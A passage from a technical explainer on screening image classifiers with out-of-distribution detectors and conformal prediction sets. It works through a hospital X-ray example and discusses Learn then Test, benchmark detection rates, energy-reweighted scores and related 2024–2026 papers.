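Like a detector, a radiologist who acts on one-label sets and double-checks the rest is selecting inputs, and the 90% guarantee doesn't apply to the one-label sets alone. Jin and Ren cite an earlier analysis of drug discovery data in which more than 30% of the candidates with the prediction set {active} were not active, even though the miscoverage level was 1%. All the data in that analysis were in-distribution, so the failure came from selection alone.

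JOMI can also handle this case, because the selection rule may depend on the size or contents of a preliminary set. The hospital would first run ordinary conformal prediction, select the one-label sets, and then recalibrate them against calibration examples that would also have received one label. Some of the new sets may contain more than one label.

### Choosing both cutoffs together

The methods so far fix the screen first and adjust the conformal step to it. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose both cutoffs in a single search with their general method, Learn then Test. Their predictor abstains if $D(x) \ge \tau$. Otherwise it returns

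$$\{y : s(x,y) \le q\} \,\cup\, \{\text{the label with the lowest score}\}$$

The user sets limits on two error rates for familiar inputs:

$$R_1 = P(\text{abstain}), \qquad R_2 = P(\text{miss} \mid \text{not abstain})$$

$R_1$ is the false rejection rate and $R_2$ is the miscoverage among accepted inputs. A higher $\tau$ lowers $R_1$, and for a given $\tau$, a higher $q$ lowers $R_2$. One therefore picks the lowest $\tau$ that keeps false rejections within the limit, to make the screen as strict as possible, and then the lowest $q$ that keeps coverage high enough, to make the sets as small as possible.

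With 1,001 values for each cutoff, there are about a million pairs $(\tau, q)$, and some will have acceptable error rates on the calibration data by luck. Learn then Test starts from the hypothesis that at least one of a pair's error rates exceeds its limit, and keeps the pair only if the calibration data give enough evidence to reject this hypothesis. It computes a p-value for each of the two error rates and uses the larger one, so both p-values have to be small enough.

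The simplest way to allow for so many tests is to divide the permitted error probability $\delta$ by their number. With $\delta = 0.1$, each pair would then need a p-value below about one in ten million. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the structure of the problem to avoid such a severe requirement. One of their searches runs in two stages:

1. Start with the highest $\tau$, which flags almost nothing, and lower it step by step. At each step, test at level $\delta/2$ whether the false rejection rate is within its limit, and stop at the first failure.
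2. Keep the last $\tau$ that passed. Start with the highest $q$ and lower it in the same way, testing miscoverage among the accepted calibration examples.

Each stage can use the full level $\delta/2$ at every step because the order is fixed in advance. The search can end with an unsafe cutoff only if it gets past the first unsafe value on its path, which has probability at most $\delta/2$. The other searches in the paper spread $\delta$ over the grid of pairs and pass on the unused part whenever a pair succeeds.

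The tests allow fewer errors than the limits themselves would. With 8,000 calibration images, a 5% limit on false rejections and $\delta = 0.1$, a value of $\tau$ passes a standard binomial test if it flags at most 367 images, or 4.6%. If the true rate were 5%, a count that low would occur less than one time in twenty. For a 1% limit on miscoverage and about 7,600 accepted images, the search allows about 61 misses, compared with 76 at exactly 1%.

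This extra caution gives a stronger guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration data, every pair the method keeps satisfies both limits. The hospital can therefore choose any of these pairs, even after looking at the same data again. The earlier guarantees were averages over calibration sets, whereas this one applies to a hospital's own cutoffs unless its calibration set is among the unlucky 10%. The limits still apply only to averages over patients.

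Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method in 2021 with a DenseNet network on CIFAR-10, using ODIN as the detector and randomised APS as the nonconformity score. They set limits of 5% for false rejections and 1% for miscoverage, with $\delta = 0.1$. Over 1,000 random splits into 8,000 calibration and 2,000 test images, one of the grid-based searches exceeded a limit in 10% of cases, the most that $\delta$ permits. The screen also flagged more than 99% of 10,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs. That result comes from an older network and one collection that ODIN separates easily, so it can't be used to predict how well the screen would work in a hospital.

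In the experiment, all the ODIN scores on CIFAR-10 were between 0.890 and 0.899, because the temperature was so high that even the top class had a probability of only about 0.1. Just nine of the thousand candidate cutoffs fell in that range, so the team had to rescale the scores before the search for a cutoff would work properly.

Because every accepted input keeps its best label, an empty set can only mean that the detector flagged the input. Without this rule, some conformal scores could still give an empty set for an unfamiliar input that the detector missed. Plain APS returned an empty set for the dog, but here the dog would get at least {tuberculosis} if the detector missed it. Any input of no known class that passes the screen gets a wrong set. Neither error rate includes these errors, because both count only familiar inputs.

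## What screening costs and what it misses

Suppose 1,000 images reach the screened X-ray classifier, and 50 of them are OOD with no valid label. The screen has a false rejection rate of 5%, and the prediction sets cover exactly 95% of the familiar images that pass. On average, the screen rejects 47.5 of the 950 familiar images. The other results depend on the screen's detection rate.

| | No screen | 90% detection | 40% detection |
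|---|---|---|---|
| OOD images that pass | 50 | 5 | 30 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 92.5 | 67.5 |
| False alarms among abstentions | none | 51% | 70% |
| Coverage among accepted images | 90.3% | 94.5% | 91.9% |

Let $\pi$ be the share of OOD inputs, $r$ the false rejection rate and $d$ the detection rate. A share $\pi(1-d)$ of all inputs then passes undetected, and

$$\text{false alarms among abstentions} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,r}{(1-\pi)\,r + \pi d}$$

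$$\text{coverage among accepted inputs} = \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-\pi)(1-r)}{(1-\pi)(1-r) + \pi(1-d)}$$

The rarer OOD images are, the larger the share of abstentions that are false alarms. With 10 OOD images in 1,000 and a detection rate of 90%, 85% of abstentions are false alarms. With one in 1,000 and the same detection rate, the share is 98%. Reviewers then see about fifty proper X-rays for every OOD image and may stop looking carefully.

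Coverage is a poor measure of the detector when OOD images are rare. With 10 OOD images in 1,000, coverage is 94.9% if the detector catches 90% of them and 94.4% if it catches 40%. To find the detection rate, a hospital has to test the detector on images it knows to be OOD.

### Detection rates on recent benchmarks

Benchmark papers usually report FPR@95, the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its cutoff accepts 95% of the ID inputs. One minus this number is the detection rate at a 5% false rejection rate. (Some papers reverse the roles and report the share of ID inputs that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones, so the definition is worth checking.)

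*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector built on a vision-language model, which measures how well an image matches a piece of text. On the usual definition, its results correspond to these detection rates:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Relation | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Textures | far | 82% |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | far | 68% |
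| ImageNet | NINCO (photographs of other classes) | near | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | MNIST digits | far | over 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 63% |

"Near" unfamiliar images resemble the known classes in some way, and "far" ones are clearly different. The 40% column in the first table is therefore realistic for near images, and 90% is a good result for far ones.

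Larger classifiers do better on NINCO, but a newer benchmark is much harder for them. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 photographs from the ImageNet validation set that are wrongly labelled and fit no other ImageNet class. One shows a Denison barb, a small striped fish, labelled "electric ray". Two annotators checked each image using reverse image search and a language model's description, and a third joined them when they disagreed.

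With EVA02-L, a large image classifier, even the best detector's miss rate was 3.8 times as high on these images as on the NINCO photographs. The best of eight such classifiers, each tried with 21 detectors, had a detection rate of 36%. No combination of model and detector caught more than 49%, even though Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector after seeing the results, which a hospital can't do. But these images are harder than typical near-OOD images, because the people who checked the original labels had already misjudged every one of them.

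The distinction between near and far doesn't explain every result. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tests a detector that uses the top softmax probability of a vision-language model. When the familiar images were pets, the detector flagged between 91% and 98% of NINCO photographs, depending on the model. When they were satellite images, it flagged at most 1.3% of the same photographs, even though these look nothing like satellite images. The models probably gave the satellite images low top probabilities too, so a cutoff that accepts 95% of them has to be very low, and almost any image passes it.

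### Why close relatives matter most

*Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* argues that near-OOD inputs are more likely to cause catastrophic failures because their features resemble those of known classes. This similarity helps an image pass the screen, and it can also give one label a high probability, which produces a small prediction set.

People are also less likely to catch the mistake when a chest X-ray shows a disease outside the classifier's classes, because the X-ray looks routine and {tuberculosis} is a plausible answer for it. A radiologist who opens an image of a dog or a knee will recognise it at once, even without a detector.

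Suppose 10 of the 50 OOD images are distant and 40 are close relatives, and the screen detects 95% of the distant images and 35% of the close relatives. It detects 47% overall and misses, on average, 0.5 distant images and 26 close relatives. Nearly all the missed images are close relatives, which a person would also struggle to spot.

### How precise the measured rates are

A benchmark measures false rejections on a finite set of familiar images, so the result depends partly on which images happen to be in it. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, apply the conformal p-values of Bates and colleagues to this problem. For a target of $r$ and $n$ calibration images, a screen's true false rejection rate follows a known distribution across calibration sets:

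$$\text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\,r \rfloor$$

They checked this on more than 530,000 photographs of house numbers, which they divided into 53 calibration sets of 10,000. For each set, they chose a cutoff with a target false rejection rate of 10% and measured the actual rate on the remaining photographs. The 53 rates closely followed the predicted distribution, which has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

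Novello and colleagues replace each measured false rejection rate with a higher, corrected one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate is no higher than the corrected rate at every cutoff. The simplest correction adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$, which is 1.5 percentage points for $n = 10{,}000$ images and $\delta = 0.01$. They mostly use a tighter correction that they compute by simulation.

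AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate. Conformal AUROC is the same area computed with the corrected false rejection rates. The correction moves the curve to the right, which shrinks the area. If the margin is 1.5 points everywhere, the area shrinks by at most 1.5 points. Conformal FPR applies the same correction at a single cutoff.

At $\delta = 0.01$, the correction usually lowered scores by 1 to 2 points. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on near-OOD images, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 80.4% to 78.9%. The top four of the eighteen methods in that test were within 0.4 points of one another, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. But the correction lowers every method's score by a similar amount, so it hardly changes their order.

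Conformal AUROC is useful for certifying a detector because it accounts for the chance that a lucky sample of in-distribution images made the detector look better than it is. But it uses the benchmark's detection rate without correction. If the OOD images a hospital encounters differ from those in the benchmark, the corrected AUROC can still be far too optimistic.

### Strays in the reference images

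Images that don't belong can also easily get into data treated as familiar. The 655 photographs make up 1.3% of the ImageNet validation set, the standard source of ID images for large detection benchmarks.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* gives a bound that explains why such contamination usually makes a screen too lenient. For $n_0$ familiar images, $n_1$ strays and a target of $r$,

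$$\text{false rejection rate} \;\le\; r - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1 - r - F\big)$$

where $F$ is the expected share of the strays that score at or below the cutoff. If strays scored like familiar images, $F$ would be about $1-r$ and the rate would stay near its target. Strays usually score higher, which makes $F$ smaller and lowers the bound.

In the earlier example with 50 stray knee X-rays among 999 calibration images, a target of 1% puts the cutoff at the 41st lowest knee score, so $F$ is 0.82. The false rejection rate is then at most 0.1%, an apparent improvement, but the screen catches only 20% of new knee X-rays. At a target of 5%, it would catch 98% of them, because the cutoff falls to the lowest knee score. Contamination weakens the screen most when the target is below the share of strays in the calibration set.

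The paper's experiments used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other image collections as outliers. When the target false rejection rate was 1% and outliers made up 5% of the reference set, the actual rate was 0.4%, and a clean reference set would have caught about twice as many outliers. Deleting the highest-scoring 5% of the reference images raised the false rejection rate to 3.6%, because it removed unusual familiar images along with the outliers.

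Labelling the 50 highest-scoring images by hand and removing only the confirmed outliers worked much better. The false rejection rate was 0.8%, and the screen caught 1.8 times as many outliers as without cleaning. Labelling 50 random images instead, to build a small clean reference set, was useless at this target because a p-value computed from 50 images can't be below 1/51, or about 2%.

The labelling has to be careful. Rozumnyi and colleagues reviewed 474 ImageNet photographs that earlier annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class. They confirmed only 205 of those labels and found a valid ImageNet object in 197 of the other photographs.

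### The objection that detectors measure the wrong thing

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) rejects the usual approach to screening, which is meant to detect whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Feature-based detectors measure whether the network's features for an input are far from those of the training images, and logit-based detectors measure whether the network's label prediction is uncertain. Both measurements can stay the same when the distribution changes, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart.

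In one demonstration, a network was trained on airplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. The same overlap also causes detectors that use the logits to fail.

They also tried to measure how well any feature-based detector could do. For four ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real detector has. On the hardest collections, it still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible, which seems a little strong, since a curved boundary might do better than the flat one a linear classifier draws.

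Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector may be unable to pick it out. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But finding those directions required the OOD images, and the best directions for one collection made detection worse on others. According to Li, Lu and colleagues, larger models, Bayesian methods and training on outliers don't solve the underlying problem.

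### What the learnability theorems rule out

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs from in-distribution (ID) examples alone. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest its class of models allows as the number of examples grows, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

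If the two distributions can overlap, this is impossible in general, because the same image could come from either. Separation alone isn't enough, because a finite sample leaves gaps, and a new image in a gap could be a rare image from the familiar distribution or an OOD one. Both possibilities are compatible with the same training data, so the algorithm makes the same decision in both cases and is wrong in one of them.

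Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen this negative result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that separation alone isn't sufficient even if the algorithm can collect as many examples as it likes before it stops. But detection becomes learnable if every OOD input is more than a fixed distance $\tau$ from every possible familiar input. The algorithm then accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example and rejects the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false rejections become rarer as the training examples fill in the familiar region.

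How many examples this takes depends on how spread out the familiar data are. If they fit within a region of known size, one sample size works for all the distributions under consideration. Otherwise the algorithm still succeeds with enough examples, but no single sample size works for all of them. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results for separated distributions whose densities change smoothly.

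Fang and colleagues suggest that practical detectors work because real data have helpful properties of this kind and because benchmarks test average cases, while the theorems concern the worst case. They also find that detection is learnable when OOD images clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

These are good arguments against the claim that detection is impossible, and they fit the high detection rates on distant images. They don't resolve the problem raised by the experiment with cats and dogs. Images of the two animals may be far apart, but a detector that receives only the network's features can't use that distance if the network has discarded it. The positive results also depend on a gap or on smoothness, and inputs closely related to the known classes are the most likely to lack a clear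 gap.

Another reply is to train the detector on unfamiliar examples as well. A hospital could collect unlabelled images from its daily work, including some OOD ones, and train the detector on them. The theorems don't apply to this approach, since they assume training without OOD data, but it prepares the detector mainly for the kinds of OOD images in the collection.

### The cost of running a screen

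Free energy takes almost no extra computation, because the network has already produced the logits. A nearest-neighbour detector has to store the features of many familiar images and search through them, and ODIN needs extra passes through the network. A separate detection model is another system to maintain. If the hospital replaces a scanner or updates the classifier, someone has to check the detector and probably recalibrate its cutoff.

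Screening also requires data. Besides the images used to set the two cutoffs, the hospital needs another set to test the whole pipeline. To estimate the detection rate, it needs examples of the out-of-distribution images it expects to receive.

People then have to review the abstentions. In the example with 90% detection, there are 92.5 per 1,000 images. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes about 4.6 hours, about half of it spent on proper X-rays.

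Many of those X-rays would have received a correct set. If coverage among the 47.5 rejected familiar X-rays were also 95%, the screen would withhold about 45 correct sets. The real number is probably lower, because detectors tend to reject images that the classifier gets wrong.

Unusual images with valid labels are a harder case. An X-ray of a child with pneumonia is OOD for a classifier calibrated on adults, so rejecting it may count as a success on a benchmark. But if the classifier would have included pneumonia in the set, the hospital loses a correct answer. Li, Lu and colleagues complain that researchers now often try to detect such shifts instead of building models that can handle them.

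### Setting the cutoff from costs

A 5% false rejection rate is a convention. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the cutoff from the costs of the possible mistakes instead. Their rule applies to a classifier that returns one label. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of rejecting a familiar input, $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting an OOD input, and $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of accepting a familiar input and mislabelling it. The best possible rule rejects $x$ when

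$$(1-c_{\text{in}}-c_{\text{out}})\,\big(1-p_{(1)}(x)\big) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} \;>\; c_{\text{in}}$$

Here $p_{(1)}(x)$ is the true probability of the most likely label when $x$ is a familiar input, and $P_{\text{out}}(x)/P_{\text{in}}(x)$ is how many times as likely $x$ is under the OOD distribution as under the familiar one. The left side is the expected loss from accepting $x$ and the right side is the loss from rejecting it, both divided by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$.

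If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the rule rejects inputs with low confidence, which is Chow's rule from 1970. If $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ add up to 1, the rule depends only on the density ratio.

Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a wrong label on a familiar X-ray 10, and any label on an OOD image 20. An OOD image that the screen catches still needs a review, so catching it saves 19. If 5% of images are OOD, the three costs, weighted by how common each kind of image is, are:

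- $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ for mislabelling a familiar image
- $0.95 \times 1 = 0.95$ for rejecting a familiar image
- $0.05 \times 19 = 0.95$ for accepting an OOD image

Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 doesn't affect the decision, so the rule becomes: reject when $10\,(1-p_{(1)}) + P_{\text{out}}/P_{\text{in}} > 1$.

For the dog photograph, with a top probability of 0.97, the first term is 0.3, so the rule rejects it if the density ratio is above 0.7. An image with a top probability of 0.92 is rejected if the ratio is above 0.2, and an image with a top probability below 0.9 is always rejected. If only 1% of images are OOD, the density ratio cutoff for the dog photograph rises to about 3.6, because it takes stronger evidence to conclude that an image is OOD when such images are rarer. For prediction sets, the chance that the set omits the true label would replace $1-p_{(1)}$.

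A hospital that can't assign a penalty to every outcome can start from the number of inputs its reviewers can handle. In Narasimhan and colleagues' method, the user chooses the penalty for accepting an OOD input and the share of inputs to reject. The method then adjusts the penalty for rejecting an input until the rule rejects that share.

The difficulty is that the density ratio is unknown. One version of their method replaces it with an existing detector score, and another learns it from unlabelled traffic. They measured performance by the average penalty for errors among accepted inputs across all rejection rates. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and images of house numbers as OOD, this was 0.307 for softmax confidence and 0.205 for their best version. On ImageNet, one version did best on five of eight OOD collections but was worse than softmax confidence on the other three.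 The version that learns from traffic often did best when the OOD inputs in testing came from the same source as those in training, and often lost its advantage when they didn't.

### What a second score adds

Softmax confidence already rejects some OOD inputs, so a separate detector helps only if it catches others. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that use one score with systems that use two. The two-score system accepts an input only if a detector score and softmax confidence both pass their cutoffs. The aim is to accept familiar inputs that the classifier labels correctly and to reject everything else.

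The F1 score here is high when most accepted inputs are correct and the system accepts most of the inputs it could label correctly. For a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-100, adding the best second score raised F1 from 67.4 to 67.7 on near-OOD images and from 57.0 to 59.2 on far-OOD images. A second score can't lower F1 in this test, because the search picks the best pair of cutoffs on the test data and can ignore one score. Since these conditions favour the second score, the 0.3-point gain on near-OOD images is close to nothing.

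Another measure averages the error rate among accepted inputs over all acceptance rates, counting every accepted OOD input as an error. For DeiT-B, an ImageNet network, the best detector lowered this average from 24.1% to 22.6% with near-OOD images and from 9.8% to 7.7% with far-OOD images. The near-OOD gain was larger for DINOv3, a newer network, where one detector lowered the average from 16.8% to 14.6%.

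Training the classifier better can help more than adding a detector. Li, Sha and colleagues combined several training techniques, including blending pairs of images and averaging the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100 with near-OOD images, this cut the average error from 20.2% to 17.3% using softmax confidence alone. Without the new training, adding the best second score cut it only to 19.6%. But with DINOv3, the detector helped more than the training.

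They also tested whether cutoffs chosen on one kind of OOD image work on another, using CIFAR-10 to choose the cutoffs and handwritten digits to test them. The two-score system reached an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. It would have reached 31.9 with cutoffs chosen on the digits themselves, so the mismatch lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

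## Scores that enlarge the set for unfamiliar inputs

An unfamiliar image that the detector misses receives a prediction set as if it were a proper X-ray. A nonconformity score that accounts for unfamiliarity could still give that image a large set, and it would also give some protection to a hospital without a detector. Such a score has to use information that the softmax output lacks. The easiest to obtain is the overall level of the logits.

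### Energy reweighting

Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply a base score, such as APS, by a factor that depends on the free energy $F(x)$:

$$s_E(x,y) = s(x,y)\,G(x), \qquad G(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{-\beta F(x)}\big)$$

The function $G$ is a softplus, which keeps the factor positive, since a negative factor would reverse the order of the labels. $G$ nearly equals the negative free energy when that is well above zero, and it shrinks towards zero when all the logits are very low. The experiments use $\beta = 1$, and larger values hardly change the sets. The rest of the conformal step stays the same.

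The logits (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) and (3, -2, -2, -2, -2) from the earlier example give the same softmax output, so without randomisation the APS scores of the five labels are 0.974, 0.980, 0.987, 0.993 and 1 for both. Suppose calibration sets the threshold for the reweighted scores at 9.8.

| Logits | $G(x)$ | Reweighted APS scores | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10.03 | 9.76, 9.83, 9.90, 9.96, 10.03 | 1 |
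| 3, -2, -2, -2, -2 | 3.07 | 2.99, 3.01, 3.03, 3.05, 3.07 | 5 |

The input that triggers a weak response gets all five labels. Dividing both sides of $s(x,y)\,G(x) \le \hat{q}$ by $G(x)$ gives an equivalent rule, which keeps the ordinary APS score but compares it with a threshold that varies by input:

$$s(x,y) \le \frac{\hat{q}}{G(x)}$$

This threshold is 0.977 for the input with the high logits and 3.19 for the other. No APS score exceeds 1, so a threshold of 3.19 puts every label in the prediction set.

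Coverage on familiar inputs still holds because $G(x)$ depends only on the input and the trained network. The reweighted score is therefore a fixed nonconformity score, and the ranking argument applies to it unchanged. The hospital has to recompute and re-sort all the calibration scores, since each one gets its own factor. It also has to choose the method's two temperatures, one for the softmax output and one inside the free energy, using data outside the calibration set.

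LAC needs a different formula. Akhavan Attar and colleagues divide the base score $-p_y(x)$ by $G(x)$, so a label enters the set only if its probability reaches a cutoff proportional to $G(x)$. If that cutoff is 0.30 for the input with the high logits, it is 0.09 for the other one. The four lower labels have a probability of only 0.007 each, so both inputs still get one label, even though the same factor filled the APS set.

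### Results on photographs of places

The table shows the average set size for the ResNet-56 network calibrated on CIFAR-100, before and after reweighting. The errors for Places365 appear to be standard deviations over ten trials.

| Score | CIFAR-100, 90% coverage | Places365, same threshold | CIFAR-100, 95% coverage | Places365, same threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS | 3.17 → 3.16 | 6.18 ± 0.25 → 86.76 ± 0.94 | 6.91 → 6.49 | 14.91 ± 0.81 → 93.40 ± 0.53 |
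| RAPS | 3.13 → 3.13 | 3.70 ± 0.04 → 5.53 ± 0.07 | 8.17 → 6.18 | 8.95 ± 0.47 → 9.05 ± 0.49 |
| SAPS | 2.87 → 2.87 | 3.78 ± 0.05 → 5.55 ± 0.10 | 7.47 → 5.94 | 8.82 ± 0.46 → 9.53 ± 0.18 |

Reweighting makes the APS sets much larger. The averages are now high enough to show that few sets are small, which the averages without reweighting were not. With 100 classes and an average set size of 86.76, at most 13.5% of the photographs can have received one or two labels. At 95% coverage, the limit is 6.7%.

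At 90% coverage, the RAPS and SAPS sets grow by just under two labels, which is far more than the variation between trials but not much of a warning. At 95% coverage, the RAPS increase of 0.10 is well within the error, and the SAPS increase of 0.71 is probably real but less than one label. Sets for unfamiliar images still become larger relative to sets for familiar images at 95%, mainly because the sets for familiar images shrink. The average RAPS set was 10% larger on Places365 than on CIFAR-100 before reweighting and 46% larger after it.

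The gap between the scores follows from their formulas. The last label in the APS ranking has a running total of 1, so its reweighted score is $G(x)$, and an image gets all 100 labels as soon as $G(x)$ falls to $\hat{q}$. When the output is confident, all the running totals are close to 1, so the labels enter the set almost together. Reweighted APS therefore produces few set sizes between one label and all 100 on such images.

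With the settings in this experiment, RAPS adds 0.2 to a label's score for every rank after the second, so the last of 100 labels scores 20.6 before reweighting. If the effective threshold is 2 for an image the model classifies confidently, APS returns all 100 labels and RAPS returns seven. SAPS has a similar penalty. Adding free energy to RAPS or SAPS leaves the penalty in place, so it still limits the size of the sets.

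The APS result is surprisingly good. Given the averages at 90% coverage, at least 74% of the Places365 photographs must have received 50 labels or more, compared with at most 6.3% of the CIFAR-100 images. In Liu and colleagues' test with CIFAR-10, free energy caught only 67% of unfamiliar images when it wrongly rejected 5% of familiar ones. CIFAR-100 has more classes that are easy to confuse than CIFAR-10, so one would not expect it to be easier. The result comes from one network and one unfamiliar collection, and someone should repeat it on others, especially on images that closely resemble the known classes.

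Reweighting also helps less with difficult familiar images than the Places365 result suggests. Akhavan Attar and colleagues sorted ImageNet photographs by how far down a ResNet-50 ranked the true label. At 99% coverage, reweighting shrank the average APS set for the easiest images from 39.08 labels to 32.31. For the 66 hardest images, where the true label ranked below 100th, it enlarged the average set only from 37.82 labels to 38.45, and none of those sets contained the true label with or without reweighting.

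### When an unfamiliar input has large logits

Reweighting enlarges a set only if the network responds weakly. Suppose the dog photograph, or an X-ray with a preprocessing error, produces the logits (30, 15, 15, 15, 15), which are three times those of the confident input above. Then $G(x)$ is 30.0 and the top label's softmax probability is above 0.99999, so its reweighted score is also 30.0. With the threshold at 9.8, the set is empty, or has one label if the software always keeps the top one. (This is a calculation from the formula, not an experimental result.)

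Under randomised APS, the top label enters the set when $30u \le 9.8$, which happens 33% of the time. The other 67% of the time, the set is empty. Familiar images that are very easy for the network to classify also have large logits, so an empty set is a poor warning that an input is unfamiliar. For example, one CIFAR-100 image from Akhavan Attar and colleagues has a negative free energy of 32.49, so at this threshold its set would be empty about as often.

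Hein and colleagues' theorem shows that one logit exceeds the others by a growing margin far from the data, but it does not determine whether that logit rises. If it rises along the ray, $G(x)$ grows without limit and the set becomes empty. If all the logits fall, $G(x)$ goes to zero and the set includes every label. The method can therefore succeed in one direction and fail in another, even though softmax confidence approaches 1 in both.

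Akhavan Attar and colleagues treat the growth of the logits as an advantage. They trained a small network on two concentric classes of points and found that softmax confidence was flat over most of the plane, while the negative free energy kept rising with distance from the boundary between the classes. The rise helps distinguish an easy familiar input from a borderline one. But a point far from all the training data can also be far from the boundary, and then the same rise makes it look easy.

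They also offer a more theoretical argument, that free energy equals, up to scale and a constant, the negative log of a density over inputs:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-F(x)/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $Z$ makes the density integrate to one. If this were the density of the training data, high free energy would mean that an input is rare. However, it is only the density one gets by reading the classifier's logits this way, and ordinary training doesn't fit it to the data. If the logits rise without limit over a whole range of directions, $Z$ is infinite and the density doesn't exist. Pixel values have a fixed range, which avoids that problem, but the mismatch with the training data can remain.

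A hospital will probably see inputs that produce large logits less often than chest X-rays that show an unlisted disease but have the same features as pneumonia X-rays. These X-rays get the same small sets as pneumonia X-rays.

### Why softmax entropy is a weaker signal

The entropy of the softmax output contains the free energy as one of two terms:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x) = -F(x) - \sum_k p_k(x)\,z_k$$

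The other term cancels the overall level of the logits, which is what made free energy useful. Entropy is 10.03 - 9.87 for the logits (10, 5, 5, 5, 5) and 3.03 - 2.87 for (3, -2, -2, -2, -2), or 0.16 in both cases. Entropy also stays close to zero once one label has nearly all the probability, however large the logits become.

Luo and Colombo (2024), in *Entropy Reweighted Conformal Classification*, by contrast use entropy to make sets smaller. They divide the logits by $H(x)$ times a temperature, apply softmax again and compute the APS score. They choose the temperature that gives the smallest average set on held-out data. With a temperature of 1, this makes an overconfident output on an unfamiliar image even more confident. The gap of 5 between logits in the confident output above grows to about 32, so the top probability becomes almost exactly 1.

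Luo and Colombo argue that sharpening helps when a network is confidently wrong, because the higher score makes the wrong label harder to include. But the wrong label is then the top label, which always has the lowest APS score, so sharpening can empty the set but can't replace the wrong label with the right one. Luo and Colombo tested only on familiar data: news articles, short texts, digits and clothing.

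Akhavan Attar and colleagues tried a simpler variant, dividing the APS score by the entropy. On ImageNet at 95% coverage, this increased the average set size from 4.01 labels to 4.99, while energy reweighting reduced it to 3.84. This test also used familiar images, so it shows a drawback of using entropy but not how the variant behaves on unfamiliar images.

### Modelling what the training data leave open

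Statisticians distinguish two reasons for being unsure of a label. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the case itself, as when two diseases look the same on an X-ray. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too few similar cases, and more data could reduce it. Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores*, try to add the epistemic kind to any base score with a method called EPICSCORE:

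1. Split the calibration data into two parts.
2. On one part, compute the base scores of the true labels and fit a Bayesian model that predicts the score from the input.
3. Replace each base score $s(x,y)$ with the probability, under that model, that a score for this input would be at or below it.
4. Calibrate the new scores on the other part and build the sets as usual.

The threshold on the base score again varies by input. Where the data are sparse, the model's plausible parameter settings give different predictions, so the predicted range of scores is wide and the threshold rises. Coverage on familiar inputs holds with any Bayesian model, because the final calibration uses fresh examples.

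For a classifier, the new score has a simple form:

$$s'(x,y) = \sum_{y':\, s(x,y') \le s(x,y)} \bar{p}_{y'}(x)$$

This is APS with the softmax output replaced by $\bar{p}$, an average over plausible networks. A common shortcut, Monte Carlo dropout, is to run one network many times with random units switched off. Suppose half the runs give the dog photograph 97% for tuberculosis and half give it 97% for pneumonia. The average is 49% for each, so it takes both labels to reach a total of 90%. But if every run gives 97% for tuberculosis, the average is also 97% and the set stays small. Cabezas and colleagues say that the estimated probabilities tend to be low for all labels where training data are scarce, but in this last case tuberculosis gets a high probability even though the photograph is unlike the training data.

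The image experiment with EPICSCORE used CIFAR-100 and a random forest trained on features from a pre-trained network. The forest was right 47% of the time. When the prediction sets were grouped by size, the lowest coverage in any group was 55.3% for APS and 73.4% for EPICSCORE, against a target of 80%.

Cabezas and colleagues also compared the 150 most isolated test images with the 150 most typical ones. Both methods gave larger sets to the isolated images, and EPICSCORE's sets for them were larger than the other method's. These "outliers" were CIFAR-100 images with valid labels, chosen by their position on a two-dimensional map of the features. The experiment therefore supports EPICSCORE for rare inputs from a familiar distribution, and the paper leaves distribution shift to future work.

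### Measuring distance from the training data

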